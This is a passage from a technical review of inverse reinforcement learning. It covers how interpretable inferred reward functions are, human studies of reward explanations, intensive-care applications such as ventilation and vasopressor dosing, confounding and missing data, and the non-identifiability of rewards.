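| Decision tree | The rule that applies to a given case | The overall pattern, once the tree is large |
| Neural network | The score for any particular input | The general rule, if there is one |

Rust's running cost is a weighted sum that rises in a straight line with mileage. A curve could instead show that the cost barely rises until a certain mileage and then climbs quickly. A tree could also let the effect of mileage depend on the type of bus.

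Analysts can also fit a simple form to a complicated reward after it has been learned, as Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos did with decision trees in 2019. Michaud and colleagues object that the complicated reward may have faults that the simplified copy lacks. This is a serious problem if the machine will act on the original, but not if it uses the tree as its reward.

A readable form may fit less well, but the difference can be small. In Google's tests, a neural network matched only slightly more routes than a weighted sum did. Even a reward too long for anyone to take in can be partly inspected. Google's has a separate number for every move, and each one is easy to look up, which is how the engineers found the Nottingham gate.

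### How "what-if" explanations work

A weight on a patient's current temperature does not explain much, because the clinician can't choose that temperature. The clinician cares about what would happen to it after treatment. Bica and colleagues therefore build the reward from predicted outcomes. Their method uses a fixed set of records and has six steps.

1. Train a model on the records to predict each patient measurement at the next step, under each available action, given the patient's history h. Call these predictions φ(h, a). The training has to correct for the fact that clinicians choose treatments according to how the patient has been doing.
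2. Define the reward as a weighted sum of the predictions, r(h, a) = w · φ(h, a). For a cancer patient, this could be w₁ times the predicted tumour volume plus w₂ times the predicted side effects, with both weights negative.
3. Add up the discounted predictions along each recorded history and average them over patients. This gives the expert's totals.
4. Start with random weights and find the policy that earns the most reward under them, using the prediction model to supply the patient's next state.
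5. Estimate the totals that this policy would produce. The records cover only the clinicians' own decisions, so the method uses the recursion μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + β E[μ(h′, a′)], where h′ is the history extended by the predicted outcome and a′ is the policy's next action.
6. Set the new weights equal to the gap between the expert's totals and the closest blend of totals found so far. Repeat from step 4 until the gap is small, and keep the weights whose policy came closest to the expert.

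The team tested the method on 10,000 simulated patient histories, in which the expert's true weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten training runs, it recovered these weights better than two alternatives that used the same form of reward with an ordinary prediction model. One alternative used the patient's history and got the trade-off right, but its weights varied much more between runs. The other used only current measurements and failed to recover the weights. Its output was just as easy to read as the others', so a reader could not tell from its readability that the weights were wrong.

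On real hospital records, the method put the largest weights for antibiotic decisions on temperature and white blood cell count, which fits medical guidelines. Bica and colleagues claim only that doctors' decisions look as if they came from calculating something like φ(h, a). The predictions also require that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, a condition that is hard to satisfy with hospital data.

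In this kind of reward, the features come from the environment model. Suppose a clinician's choices depend on a single outcome, and the model predicts twice the drug's true effect on it. The choices reveal only the product of the weight and the effect, so the inferred weight will be half what it should be. A reader would conclude that the clinician cares half as much about the outcome as they do.

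### What a weight means

Bica and colleagues interpret a larger weight on tumour volume than on side effects as a sign of aggressive treatment. This interpretation can mislead, even in their own simulation, where they divide each measurement by its range (about 50 for tumour volume and 15 for side effects). One dose lowers the next tumour volume by 2.5, or a twentieth of its range, and raises side effects by 0.5, or a thirtieth of their range.

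A doctor with weights of −0.45 on tumour volume and −0.55 on side effects should treat, even though these weights seem to put side effects first. A dose gains 0.45 / 20 = 0.0225 from the smaller tumour and loses 0.55 / 30 = 0.0183 from the side effects. Withholding the dose is better only when the weight on side effects is more than 1.5 times the weight on tumour volume.

The remedy is to report each weight multiplied by the change that a typical action causes. In this example, readers would compare 0.0225 with 0.0183 and draw the right conclusion. But the estimate of that change comes from the environment model, so the report is only as accurate as the model.

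Weights are harder to interpret when features are correlated. Temperature and white cell count, for example, often rise together during an infection. If they always moved in step, on a common scale, weights of 4 and 0 would predict exactly the same choices as weights of 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. A reader shown the first pair might conclude that the clinician ignores white cells. An analyst can check for this problem by refitting the reward on resampled records to see whether weight shifts from one feature to the other, or avoid it by merging the two features into one. But to tell which feature the clinician responds to, the analyst needs patients whose temperature and white cell count diverge.

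### Looking inside a neural reward

The weights of a neural reward function are hard to interpret, so researchers probe the function instead. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to small changes in each pixel of an image, and occlusion maps, which show how much the reward changes when part of the image is blurred. They also made up unusual inputs and checked what reward the network gave them. The team trained its networks on the true reward, which should be easier than inferring it from behaviour, so their results probably overstate how sound rewards learned from behaviour are.

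In one test, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. The saliency map suggested that the reward network used only the image after the move, although the true rule needs the image before it to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal was visible. To test this, they deleted the goal, and the network output close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the network output about 0 when the agent reached the first.

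An agent trained on this reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even though the reward looks badly broken. The fault would matter in a grid containing an object that removed the goals, because the agent would go straight for that object.

Two Atari games show how difficult it is to judge a reward by inspection. In *Breakout*, the learned reward responded mostly to the position of the ball, which is sensible. In *Seaquest*, it responded mostly to the score display, which is a shortcut. The researchers then removed the score display and trained new agents. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 540, or 58% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. In *Breakout*, it scored 90, or 35%. So the reward that looked worse did better by this measure. Inspection did not predict performance here, though training is noisy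 and two games are a small sample.

Michaud and colleagues explain that these tools treat every change in the score as equally important. Doubling every reward changes all the scores without affecting any decisions, but a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best options can alter what the agent does.

This is one case of a more general objection to reading rewards, which is that rewards with identical consequences can look completely different. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, respond by simplifying the reward before anyone looks at it. They use a transformation that never changes which policy is best, whatever the dynamics:

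r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ assigns each state a number, which the agent gains as a bonus when it enters the state and loses when it leaves. The program searches for the Φ with which the reward is either zero in most places or varies smoothly over time.

The method worked well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had disguised themselves. They took a 10 × 10 grid that rewarded only the goal square and added bonuses based on distance or on random numbers. The program recovered something close to the original picture. It helped much less with rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, which still looked noisy afterwards. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise is probably real error, since no equivalent reward of this kind is free of it. The method can therefore help diagnose errors in a learned reward even when the picture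 stays noisy. They judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether other people found them clearer.

Repeating the inference also helps show how much to trust the details of a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares neural rewards that two methods inferred from the same people. The average correlation between the methods was about 0.75 for 52 people on a pedestrian task and 0.86 for 47 people on a highway task. Running the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 on the first task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the second, so a rerun changed the reward nearly as much as switching methods. Some of the disagreement may be harmless because these were raw, unsimplified rewards, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves over 40% of the variation unshared. I would trust the broad pattern in such a reward more than an odd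 value for one action in one state.

### Do people understand a reward when they see one?

The tests so far relied on researchers' own reading of the rewards. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT tested how well other people understood a robot's reward when it was explained in many different ways. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Giving people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them full or nearly full information also increased mental effort. Grouping related features was the next best approach, and it reduced mental effort when the reward was complex.

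Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured understanding in two ways. One was whether people could rank the features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise rankings shared by the person and the true reward, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, they share two rankings out of four, for a score of 0.5. The other measure was whether people could plan with the reward:

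planning score = 1 − (best possible total − person's total) / (best possible total − worst possible total).

In the first experiment, 51 people saw a 5 × 5 grid divided into one to eight regions coloured by reward, and drew a route. The less accurately the colours conveyed the reward, the worse people did. On two different grids, the correlations between inaccuracy and performance were −0.97 and −0.83 for ranking, and −0.63 and −0.68 for planning. In the second experiment, 47 people saw the rewards on a separate colour chart and had to apply them to a map. The correlations for ranking weakened to −0.47 and −0.40, and those for planning were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that lucky guesses and the extra step of translating from chart to map explain the weaker results.

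The ranking results are less impressive than they look, because ranking squares on a coloured map is close to reading off the answer. The planning results matter more for real decisions, and they were weaker even on tiny maps where the result of every move was certain. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found the same division in a statistical analysis of several measures, where knowing what an agent values and knowing what it will do were separate components of understanding.

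In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested prediction more directly. They asked 124 people with no background in AI to predict 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. After each prediction, some people saw bars that split the agent's expected future score into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. Others saw saliency maps, both kinds of explanation, or neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions.

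People who had seen the bars gave better descriptions (p = 0.012). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for hitting friends even when it attacked enemies. That is some of the best evidence that non-experts can find faults this way. But the explanations did not consistently improve predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and people who saw neither did best. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

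More recent studies have not found an easy fix. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 39 people watch simulated robots and then predict their routes. Asking people to explain their answers, or to correct a mistaken route, made no significant difference to their predictions. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and trade-offs, and they tended to predict better than the others. The comparison is weak because only two people mostly imitated what they had seen, and Narayan notes that people who reason about costs and trade-offs may simply be better at the task.

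People can answer correctly while understanding less than their answers suggest. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. Only the goal of losing a life had negative rewards, so people shown the agent's expected rewards could identify it from the minus signs alone. Explaining the policy instead of the reward does not reliably help. In *ACTER* (2024), explanations of how a simulated car could have avoided a crash did not help non-experts diagnose or correct its failures.

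Some researchers now judge an explanation by whether it helps people improve the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm asks people for new demonstrations. When asking, the arm either gives no guidance, first acts out what it has learned so far, or explains which features it is unsure about. The researchers then infer a new reward from each person's demonstrations and measure how well it performs. This test is more demanding than a questionnaire and better suited to the claim about finding faults, because a person can supply a missing preference without predicting every action.

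Predicting decisions from an inferred reward is hard because readers have to work out for themselves which decisions the reward leads to. Someone who knows how the clinician weighs recovery against the burden of treatment still can't say how often the clinician will treat, because that also depends on how well the drug works. An analyst can help by publishing the reward alongside the predicted decisions for a range of cases and the environment model used to predict them. Readers can then check the predictions against cases they know.

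## What have inferred rewards shown about treatment in intensive care?

Intensive care records describe measurements and treatments in detail but seldom include what the clinicians were trying to achieve. Asking the clinicians reveals only some of their goals. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example of a specialist who explains that a drug is meant to raise a patient's blood pressure. The specialist also keeps the dose low, because too much of the drug can itself cause shock, but may not think to mention this. An inferred reward could reveal such unstated goals. Inferring it also requires no experiments, which suits hospitals because researchers can't try arbitrary treatments on very sick people.

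All the intensive care studies below take their real patient data from versions of MIMIC, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even if the studies agree, they show little about other hospitals.

### Why the environment model is weak in hospitals

Staff measure patients at irregular times. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* that a record may contain several heart rates an hour but only one reading of blood acidity in several hours. Analysts have to fill the gaps. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) carry the last reading forward and assume a normal value before the first one, so a patient whose blood nobody has tested yet looks healthy in the data. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez add a flag to each measurement so that their model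 can at least distinguish a new reading from an old one.

Clinicians also tend to treat sicker patients more often, which can make an effective drug look harmful. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Clinicians give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 25 die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated patients. An environment model fitted to these totals would imply that the drug increases the risk of death. Since the clinicians gave it mostly to their sickest patients, the inferred reward would then suggest that they cared little about survival.

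Analysts can correct for this if the records show who was severely ill. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, weight each patient's record by the share of all patients who got the same treatment, divided by that patient's probability of getting it. In the example, a treated severe patient counts as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of a patient, and a treated mild one as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 patients. The weighting gives the correct death rates, 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it.

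If severity is not in the records, the correction fails. Chang and colleagues, like Bica and colleagues, therefore have to assume that there are no such "hidden confounders". Clinicians also respond to how a patient looks and to what the family tells them, and much of this is never recorded. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the immediate effect of a treatment is also hard to see because patients' conditions change so quickly, according to *Smart Imitator*.

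An early study of diabetes shows how a weak environment model might distort an inferred reward. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Asoh and colleagues found in 2013 that the inferred reward was highest for patients in a "medium" state. The survey suggests that keeping patients there may be the best clinicians can do. But a limit on what treatment can achieve belongs in the environment model, because including it in the reward makes clinicians appear to prefer moderate illness to health.

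### Ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give in the meantime. Long ventilation is expensive, and removing the breathing tube too early can cause complications. They used data from 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, and divided the data into ten-minute steps. The state had 13 features, including heart rate, oxygen settings, age and whether the patient was on the ventilator. Each of the eight actions combined ventilator on or off with one of four levels of propofol.

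The researchers built the reward from seven parts, with guidance from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, so the inference had to find only the seven weights. They first used Abbeel and Ng's method, which never converged. They attributed this to features that depend on the length of a patient's stay, which itself depends on things like bed shortages. They then used a Bayesian method, which scores each candidate set of weights by how probable it makes the recorded choices. For each candidate set, an algorithm estimated Q from recorded transitions, without a separate environment model.

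The inferred weights were largest for time on the ventilator (0.28) and for keeping vital signs in a stable range (0.26). Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give these two priority. On 141 admissions held back for testing, the resulting policy matched 53.9% of the clinicians' combined decisions. But a policy with seven equal weights of about 0.14, which involved no inference, matched 53.5%. If such different weights match clinicians' decisions about equally well, the match is poor evidence that either set reflects their priorities.

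The sign of the ventilator-time term is also unclear. Yu and colleagues describe the term as a penalty, but their printed formula adds it, and they do not allow negative weights. Taken literally, the formula rewards keeping a patient on the ventilator. This may be a misprint, but it affects the term with the largest weight in the result.

On ventilation alone, the policy agreed with clinicians 99.7% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach here because the state already includes whether the patient is on the ventilator, which rarely changes from one ten-minute step to the next. For a patient who comes off after 24 hours, the rule "change nothing" is right at 143 of 144 steps. The sedation results are more informative, and they are worrying for a method meant to recover what experts want. The policy matched only 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients whose treatment the researchers classed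 as expert, compared with 63.4% for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once.

### Drugs for low blood pressure

Other groups have studied vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, often by narrowing the blood vessels. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used records of 17,898 patients with sepsis in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019). They described each patient by 46 features in four-hour steps and divided the doses into five levels, including no dose.

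Lee and colleagues' method needs no explicit environment model, but it does need a good starting point. They first trained a network to imitate the clinicians and predict each patient's next state, then started the inference from its policy and internal features. Without that start, the inference did not converge, because the records show only what happens under treatment like the clinicians' own. The final policy matched 79% of doses, compared with 39% and 36% for the two rival IRL methods, but the imitation network had already matched 80%. Lee and colleagues reply that they weren't trying to copy the clinicians, and that they had found a reward under which the clinicians' policy makes sense. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the clinicians had the same reward.

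When blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low, the inferred reward was high for a large dose and low for no dose. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible. But a reward for giving the drug when blood pressure is low comes close to restating the policy. It shows when clinicians use the drug but not what they hope it will do. With a weaker drug, such a reward would lead to the wrong advice for the same reason a cloned policy would.

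Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore made the main part of their reward depend only on the patient's condition. They studied hypotension, or low blood pressure, in 16,502 patients, using half-hour steps and two treatments, vasopressors and intravenous fluids. Specialists had said that they think in categories, such as "acceptable" or "concerning", so the reward sorts each measurement into ranges and gives a value to every combination of ranges. Training determines the boundaries between ranges. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows rapidly as measurements are added. Five measurements with three ranges each make 243 combinations, but 18 make over 387 million. According to Chang and colleagues, the study modelled only five features.

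For the environment model, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found recorded patients in a similar condition who had received the same treatment, and used what happened next to one of them as the prediction. This keeps predictions close to real cases, but does not by itself remove the effect of severity of illness. A clinical expert then inspected the inferred reward and confirmed that parts of it made sense, including features he might have forgotten to list, but judged that other parts were perhaps artefacts. This is some evidence that an inferred reward can remind an expert of a goal, as originally hoped.

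Chang and colleagues also studied hypotension, using 9,404 stays divided into two-hour steps. They tracked 29 measurements that changed over time and grouped fluids and vasopressors into four levels each. Like Bica and colleagues, they based the reward on predicted outcomes, but they gave each outcome a curve instead of a single weight. They used a network with the severity correction described above to predict the next state. Because they distrusted its long-range predictions, they simulated only one step ahead and gave simulated steps half the weight of recorded ones.

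Many of the inferred reward curves look medically sensible. The reward rises once mean arterial pressure passes 65 and falls again above 100. These thresholds are close to the normal range in a reward that clinicians wrote by hand. The reward also drops when lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, rises above 2. Other parts look wrong. The reward stays high at a systolic pressure of around 200 and a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues attribute some of these oddities to artefacts of the model.

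The researchers also fitted a version with straight lines instead of curves. It matched the clinicians just as well, but implied that the clinicians wanted patients to have higher lactate and lower systolic pressure, and to be less conscious. The researchers think the straight lines fit some measurements badly, and that the method compensated by reversing the sign of related ones.

In all four studies, an alternative with a different reward, or with none, matched the clinicians about as well or better. The percentages are not comparable between rows because the actions and time steps differ.

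| Study | Source of next states | Match with clinicians | Match of an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation and sedation | Recorded transitions | 53.9% | 53.5% with equal weights |
| Vasopressors in sepsis | Recorded transitions | 79% | 80% for the imitation network |
| Hypotension, reward by ranges | Similar recorded patients | 64% | 71% for a neural network |
| Hypotension, reward by curves | Prediction model with severity correction | 74.7% | 74.8% with straight lines |

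Chang and colleagues warn against judging a reward by how closely its policy matches clinicians' decisions. They initially kept the policy close to a clone of the clinicians during training, and without that step the match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%, so a good match may come from the cloning. They also tested a simulated sepsis task with a known reward. When that reward was curved, their method came closer to it than the other methods did. But they gave their method the simulator's transition probabilities, so the task did not test what happens when the environment model is wrong.

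With real patients, the researchers judged the inferred rewards against clinical guidelines. This is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, such as a reward that favours unconscious patients. But an analyst who dismisses every departure from the guidelines as an artefact will never discover that clinicians do depart from them.

### When good doctors look inconsistent

Patients who look the same in the records often get different treatment. Some clinicians may have made mistakes or known something that the records omit. Analysts have built methods on each explanation. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez have worked on both kinds of method.

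Bovenzi and colleagues assume that some of the recorded treatment was mistaken. They studied 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis. For each illness, they sorted the patients' conditions into 200 groups and inferred a reward from all the records. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far its expected reward fell below that of the best available action. In their main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half of the records and inferred the reward again. The new policies earned more reward for hypotension patients generally. Among sepsis patients, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients, and Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that correcting poor treatment might help some groups more than others.

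However, these gains are in inferred reward, not survival. The method would also discard a doctor who departed from the usual treatment for a good but unrecorded reason. If the records omit more about one group of patients than another, this could create a gap between the groups even when their care is equally good. The sepsis reward also has at least one odd feature. Patients in the 25 most highly rewarded groups were breathing pure oxygen on average, which is a treatment for severe illness, while those in the 25 least rewarded groups averaged 94% oxygen. I would check how the oxygen data were prepared before inferring any goals from them.

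*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors correctly give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers that B is better for every patient and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Under the soft-optimal rule, the gap in value is log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 in favour of B. A planner that picked the treatment with the higher value would give B to all patients, including the quarter who need A.

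Benac and colleagues use minimum-perturbation IRL to ask how much the reward would have to change from patient to patient for the doctors' choices to look optimal. They don't try to recover the missing blood pressure.

1. Infer one reward, r̄(x, a), for all patients from the recorded measurements x and treatments a. The method has no environment model, so it applies the soft Bellman equation approximately, using the recorded next states.
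2. Freeze that reward and choose a set of reference points among the possible patient conditions.
3. Give each hospital stay its own adjustments. The reward for that stay becomes r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μ) z(μ, a), summing over the reference points μ. The closeness κ is 1 at a reference point and fades towards 0 with distance.
4. Search for adjustments z that make the stay's recorded treatments probable, while penalising their total size. A further penalty keeps the policy for unadjusted patients as it was, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.
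5. Add up the absolute values of the adjustments for each stay and average over stays. A larger average suggests that more information is missing.

In the blood pressure example, patients with low pressure would get an adjustment in favour of A. The penalty applies once per stay, so a hidden fact that affects ten decisions counts only once. The formula also has no free multiplier on z. If it had one, raising it could make the adjustments arbitrarily small, so their size would be meaningless.

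The team tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of brain tumour treatment and 1,684 intensive care stays with hypotension. In the navigation tasks, the simulated expert knew whether to turn left or right at certain places, but the records did not show why. In the other two settings, the team hid some of the measurements. The intensive care data had hourly steps, 14 clinical measurements plus time, and four possible actions: no treatment, vasopressor, fluids or both.

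| Setting | Match with one shared reward | Match with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn, one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator, one measurement hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator, two measurements hidden | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
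| Tumour simulator, only time shown | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Hospital, all recorded measurements shown | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Hospital, time and weak predictors shown | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Hospital, only time shown | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the expert had to turn, since ordinary IRL was almost perfect elsewhere. The navigation tasks are the clearest success. Two turns needed about the same adjustment as one when a single hidden fact governed both, and roughly twice as much when two independent facts did. The size of the adjustment therefore grew with the amount of hidden information, not the number of puzzling decisions. In the tumour simulator, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information, and they were largest in the months where ordinary IRL did worst.

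In the hospital data, including the measurements that matter cut the average adjustment by more than half, from 13.66 to 5.63, while adding weak predictors made almost no difference. A sensible measure of missing information should behave this way. The remaining 5.63 is harder to interpret. Benac and colleagues suggest that it reflects bedside assessments and other patient-specific context, but it would also reflect differences in doctors' habits, mistakes, and errors from the approximate treatment of the dynamics. The researchers knew that information was missing in the simulations because they had hidden it, but for the hospital data that explanation rests on their assumption that the doctors acted nearly optimally.

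The match of around 90% shows how well the method fits past decisions, not how well it would predict new ones. Benac and colleagues compare it with 50–60% for the strongest earlier methods on the same task, but they fit each stay's adjustments to that stay's own treatments. With 30 reference points and four actions, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers to explain about 59 hourly decisions, although the penalty keeps many of the numbers near zero. The adjustment is also not strictly the smallest possible, because the shared reward is fixed before the search for adjustments begins.

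The method is most useful for warning that a dataset explains treatment badly. A hospital could use it to find the conditions in which this happens, and then ask clinicians what they were looking at. Their answers would help to decide between the two explanations, because a doctor who can point to a relevant unrecorded sign probably wasn't making a mistake. Written clinical accounts may hold some of the same information. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses them to learn what sepsis treatment should aim for, and treats any reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying goal.

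### Have these rewards guided the care of patients?

None of these studies used its inferred reward to treat a patient. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that several problems needed solving before clinical use, including noisy records and the lack of an accurate environment model. Later work by one of them estimated lives saved, but only from old records.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) inferred weights for several indicators of health from 14,012 patients with sepsis. The researchers estimated that their best policy would have a mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% under the clinicians. They used off-policy evaluation to estimate the untried policy's expected total reward from existing records, then converted this into a death rate using the historical relationship between expected reward and mortality. That relationship comes from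 patients treated by clinicians in the usual way, and it may not hold under a different policy. The 11.3% was also the lowest of the estimates from seven versions of the reward, the highest of which was 17.2%.

The learned policies generally used about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians did. Clinicians may overtreat sepsis. The difference may also arise because sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often, which would lead an analysis that only partly accounts for severity to recommend lower doses. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right if the records omit some of the information about severity. They can use the records to check which past choices a reward reproduces and whether clinicians recognise the goals in it, but not whether patients would have survived under treatment they never received.

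Even a perfectly recovered reward would describe the clinicians' goals, which may differ from the patient's. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, point out that this line of work infers a single objective for the clinician and leaves out what patients say they want. A patient might accept a higher risk of needing the breathing tube again in return for less sedation, but a reward inferred from the clinician's decisions would reflect that preference only if the clinician had taken it into account.

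## What does behaviour leave undetermined even when the model is exact?

In the intensive care studies, rewards with very different weights often matched the clinicians' decisions about equally well. Sparse records and weak environment models explain only part of this. Even if an analyst had unlimited records of one expert, knew the dynamics exactly, and was right that the expert follows the soft-optimal rule, many different rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour. The reward is then not "identifiable", meaning that the data cannot single it out.

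Some of these rewards lead to the same decisions in every environment, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst picks. Others lead to the same decisions only in the environment where the expert was working, and to different decisions once that environment changes.

### How many numbers are free

With 90 mileage bins and two actions, a full reward table for the bus problem has 180 entries. Zurcher's behaviour is described by only 90 numbers, the probability of replacement in each bin, so even a perfect record of it would leave 90 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

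Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show what the free numbers are. Choose any value V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then gives the expert's policy together with those values:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

The formula follows from the soft-optimal rule, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), by replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and rearranging. The records determine π, and the analyst knows β and p, but V remains undetermined.

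Setting the value function V to zero in every state leaves the reward r = log π. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It only rewrites the policy π as a reward, and it implies that the expert has no reason to think about the future.

The soft-optimal rule at least excludes the zero reward, which in Ng and Russell's analysis fits any behaviour. If Zurcher's reward were zero everywhere, he would have replaced each engine in about half of all months, but he did not.

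### One clinician, four rewards

The clinic example shows the effect of this freedom. The clinician treats 88% of patients, and treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.7. The burden of treatment is 1 and a recovery is worth 10. In this version, recovered patients go home the next day, and the clinician receives the reward of 10 when they leave. The delay is short enough to ignore discounting.

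Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is one way to change this reward without changing the behaviour. It adds βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and Jenner and Gleave used it to tidy up learned rewards. If Φ is 10 for "recovered" and 0 for every other state, a patient's recovery earns an extra 10 and going home earns 10 less, which cancels the 10 it earned before. The clinician's total for each patient stays the same and so do the choices, so nobody could tell from the records whether this clinician values recovery or sending people home.

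An analyst can also change the reward without changing behaviour by redistributing it over next states, so that the reward for an action may depend on what happens next but its average stays the same. Suppose the burden of 1 becomes a bonus of 2 when a treated patient recovers and a penalty of 8 when the patient does not. The average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1, as before. But this reward describes a clinician who enjoys success and hates futile treatment, instead of one who finds every treatment slightly burdensome. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses missed some of the structure of the problem by letting rewards depend only on the state and action. Cao and colleagues note that this restriction is harmless in a fixed environment because only the average affects behaviour.

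That average becomes a problem when an analyst uses it in a different environment. The shaped reward pays 10 at the moment of recovery. When it is written as a reward on states and actions, treating earns 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and waiting earns 0.4 × 10 = 4. The gap is still 2, so the clinician still treats 88% of patients, but the chances of recovery, 0.7 and 0.4, are now built into the reward values.

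Suppose that the hospital switches to the weaker drug, with which 50% of treated patients recover. The four rewards make these predictions:

| Reward | Treated with the original drug | Treated with the weaker drug |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of 1, and 10 when the patient goes home | 88% | 50% |
| Burden of 1, and 10 at the moment of recovery | 88% | 50% |
| 6 for treating and 4 for waiting | 88% | 88% |
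| Bonus of 2 or penalty of 8 after treatment, and 10 when the patient goes home | 88% | 12% |

Shaping written on next states is harmless under any dynamics, because the 10 is added with each recovery, however often recoveries happen. If the same shaping is folded into states and actions, it makes the same mistake as a cloned policy. It still assigns 6 to treatment, although the weaker drug earns only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Under redistribution, the average burden of treatment rises from 1 to 3 because treatment now fails more often.

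In general, the folded version is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where p is the dynamics under which the expert acted. If an analyst knew Φ, it would be easy to take out the old p and put in the new one. But Φ is exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for fixed dynamics the only other ambiguity is in rewards for things that never happen under the expert's policy.

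Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk through generative adversarial imitation learning, a method whose reward depends on the training dynamics. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. Fu and colleagues' own method trains separate neural networks for the reward and for the shaping term, βΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and then discards the shaping. With the reward that remained, the ant developed a new crawling gait. However, the proof that this separation works requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state. The clinic meets neither condition, since recovery is uncertain and the burden comes from an action.

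### How economists pick one reward

Economists, who call the reward a payoff, have known about this problem for decades. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices leave one payoff per state undetermined. Analysts usually fix these payoffs by assumption, which is called normalisation, often by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. The choices then determine all the other payoffs.

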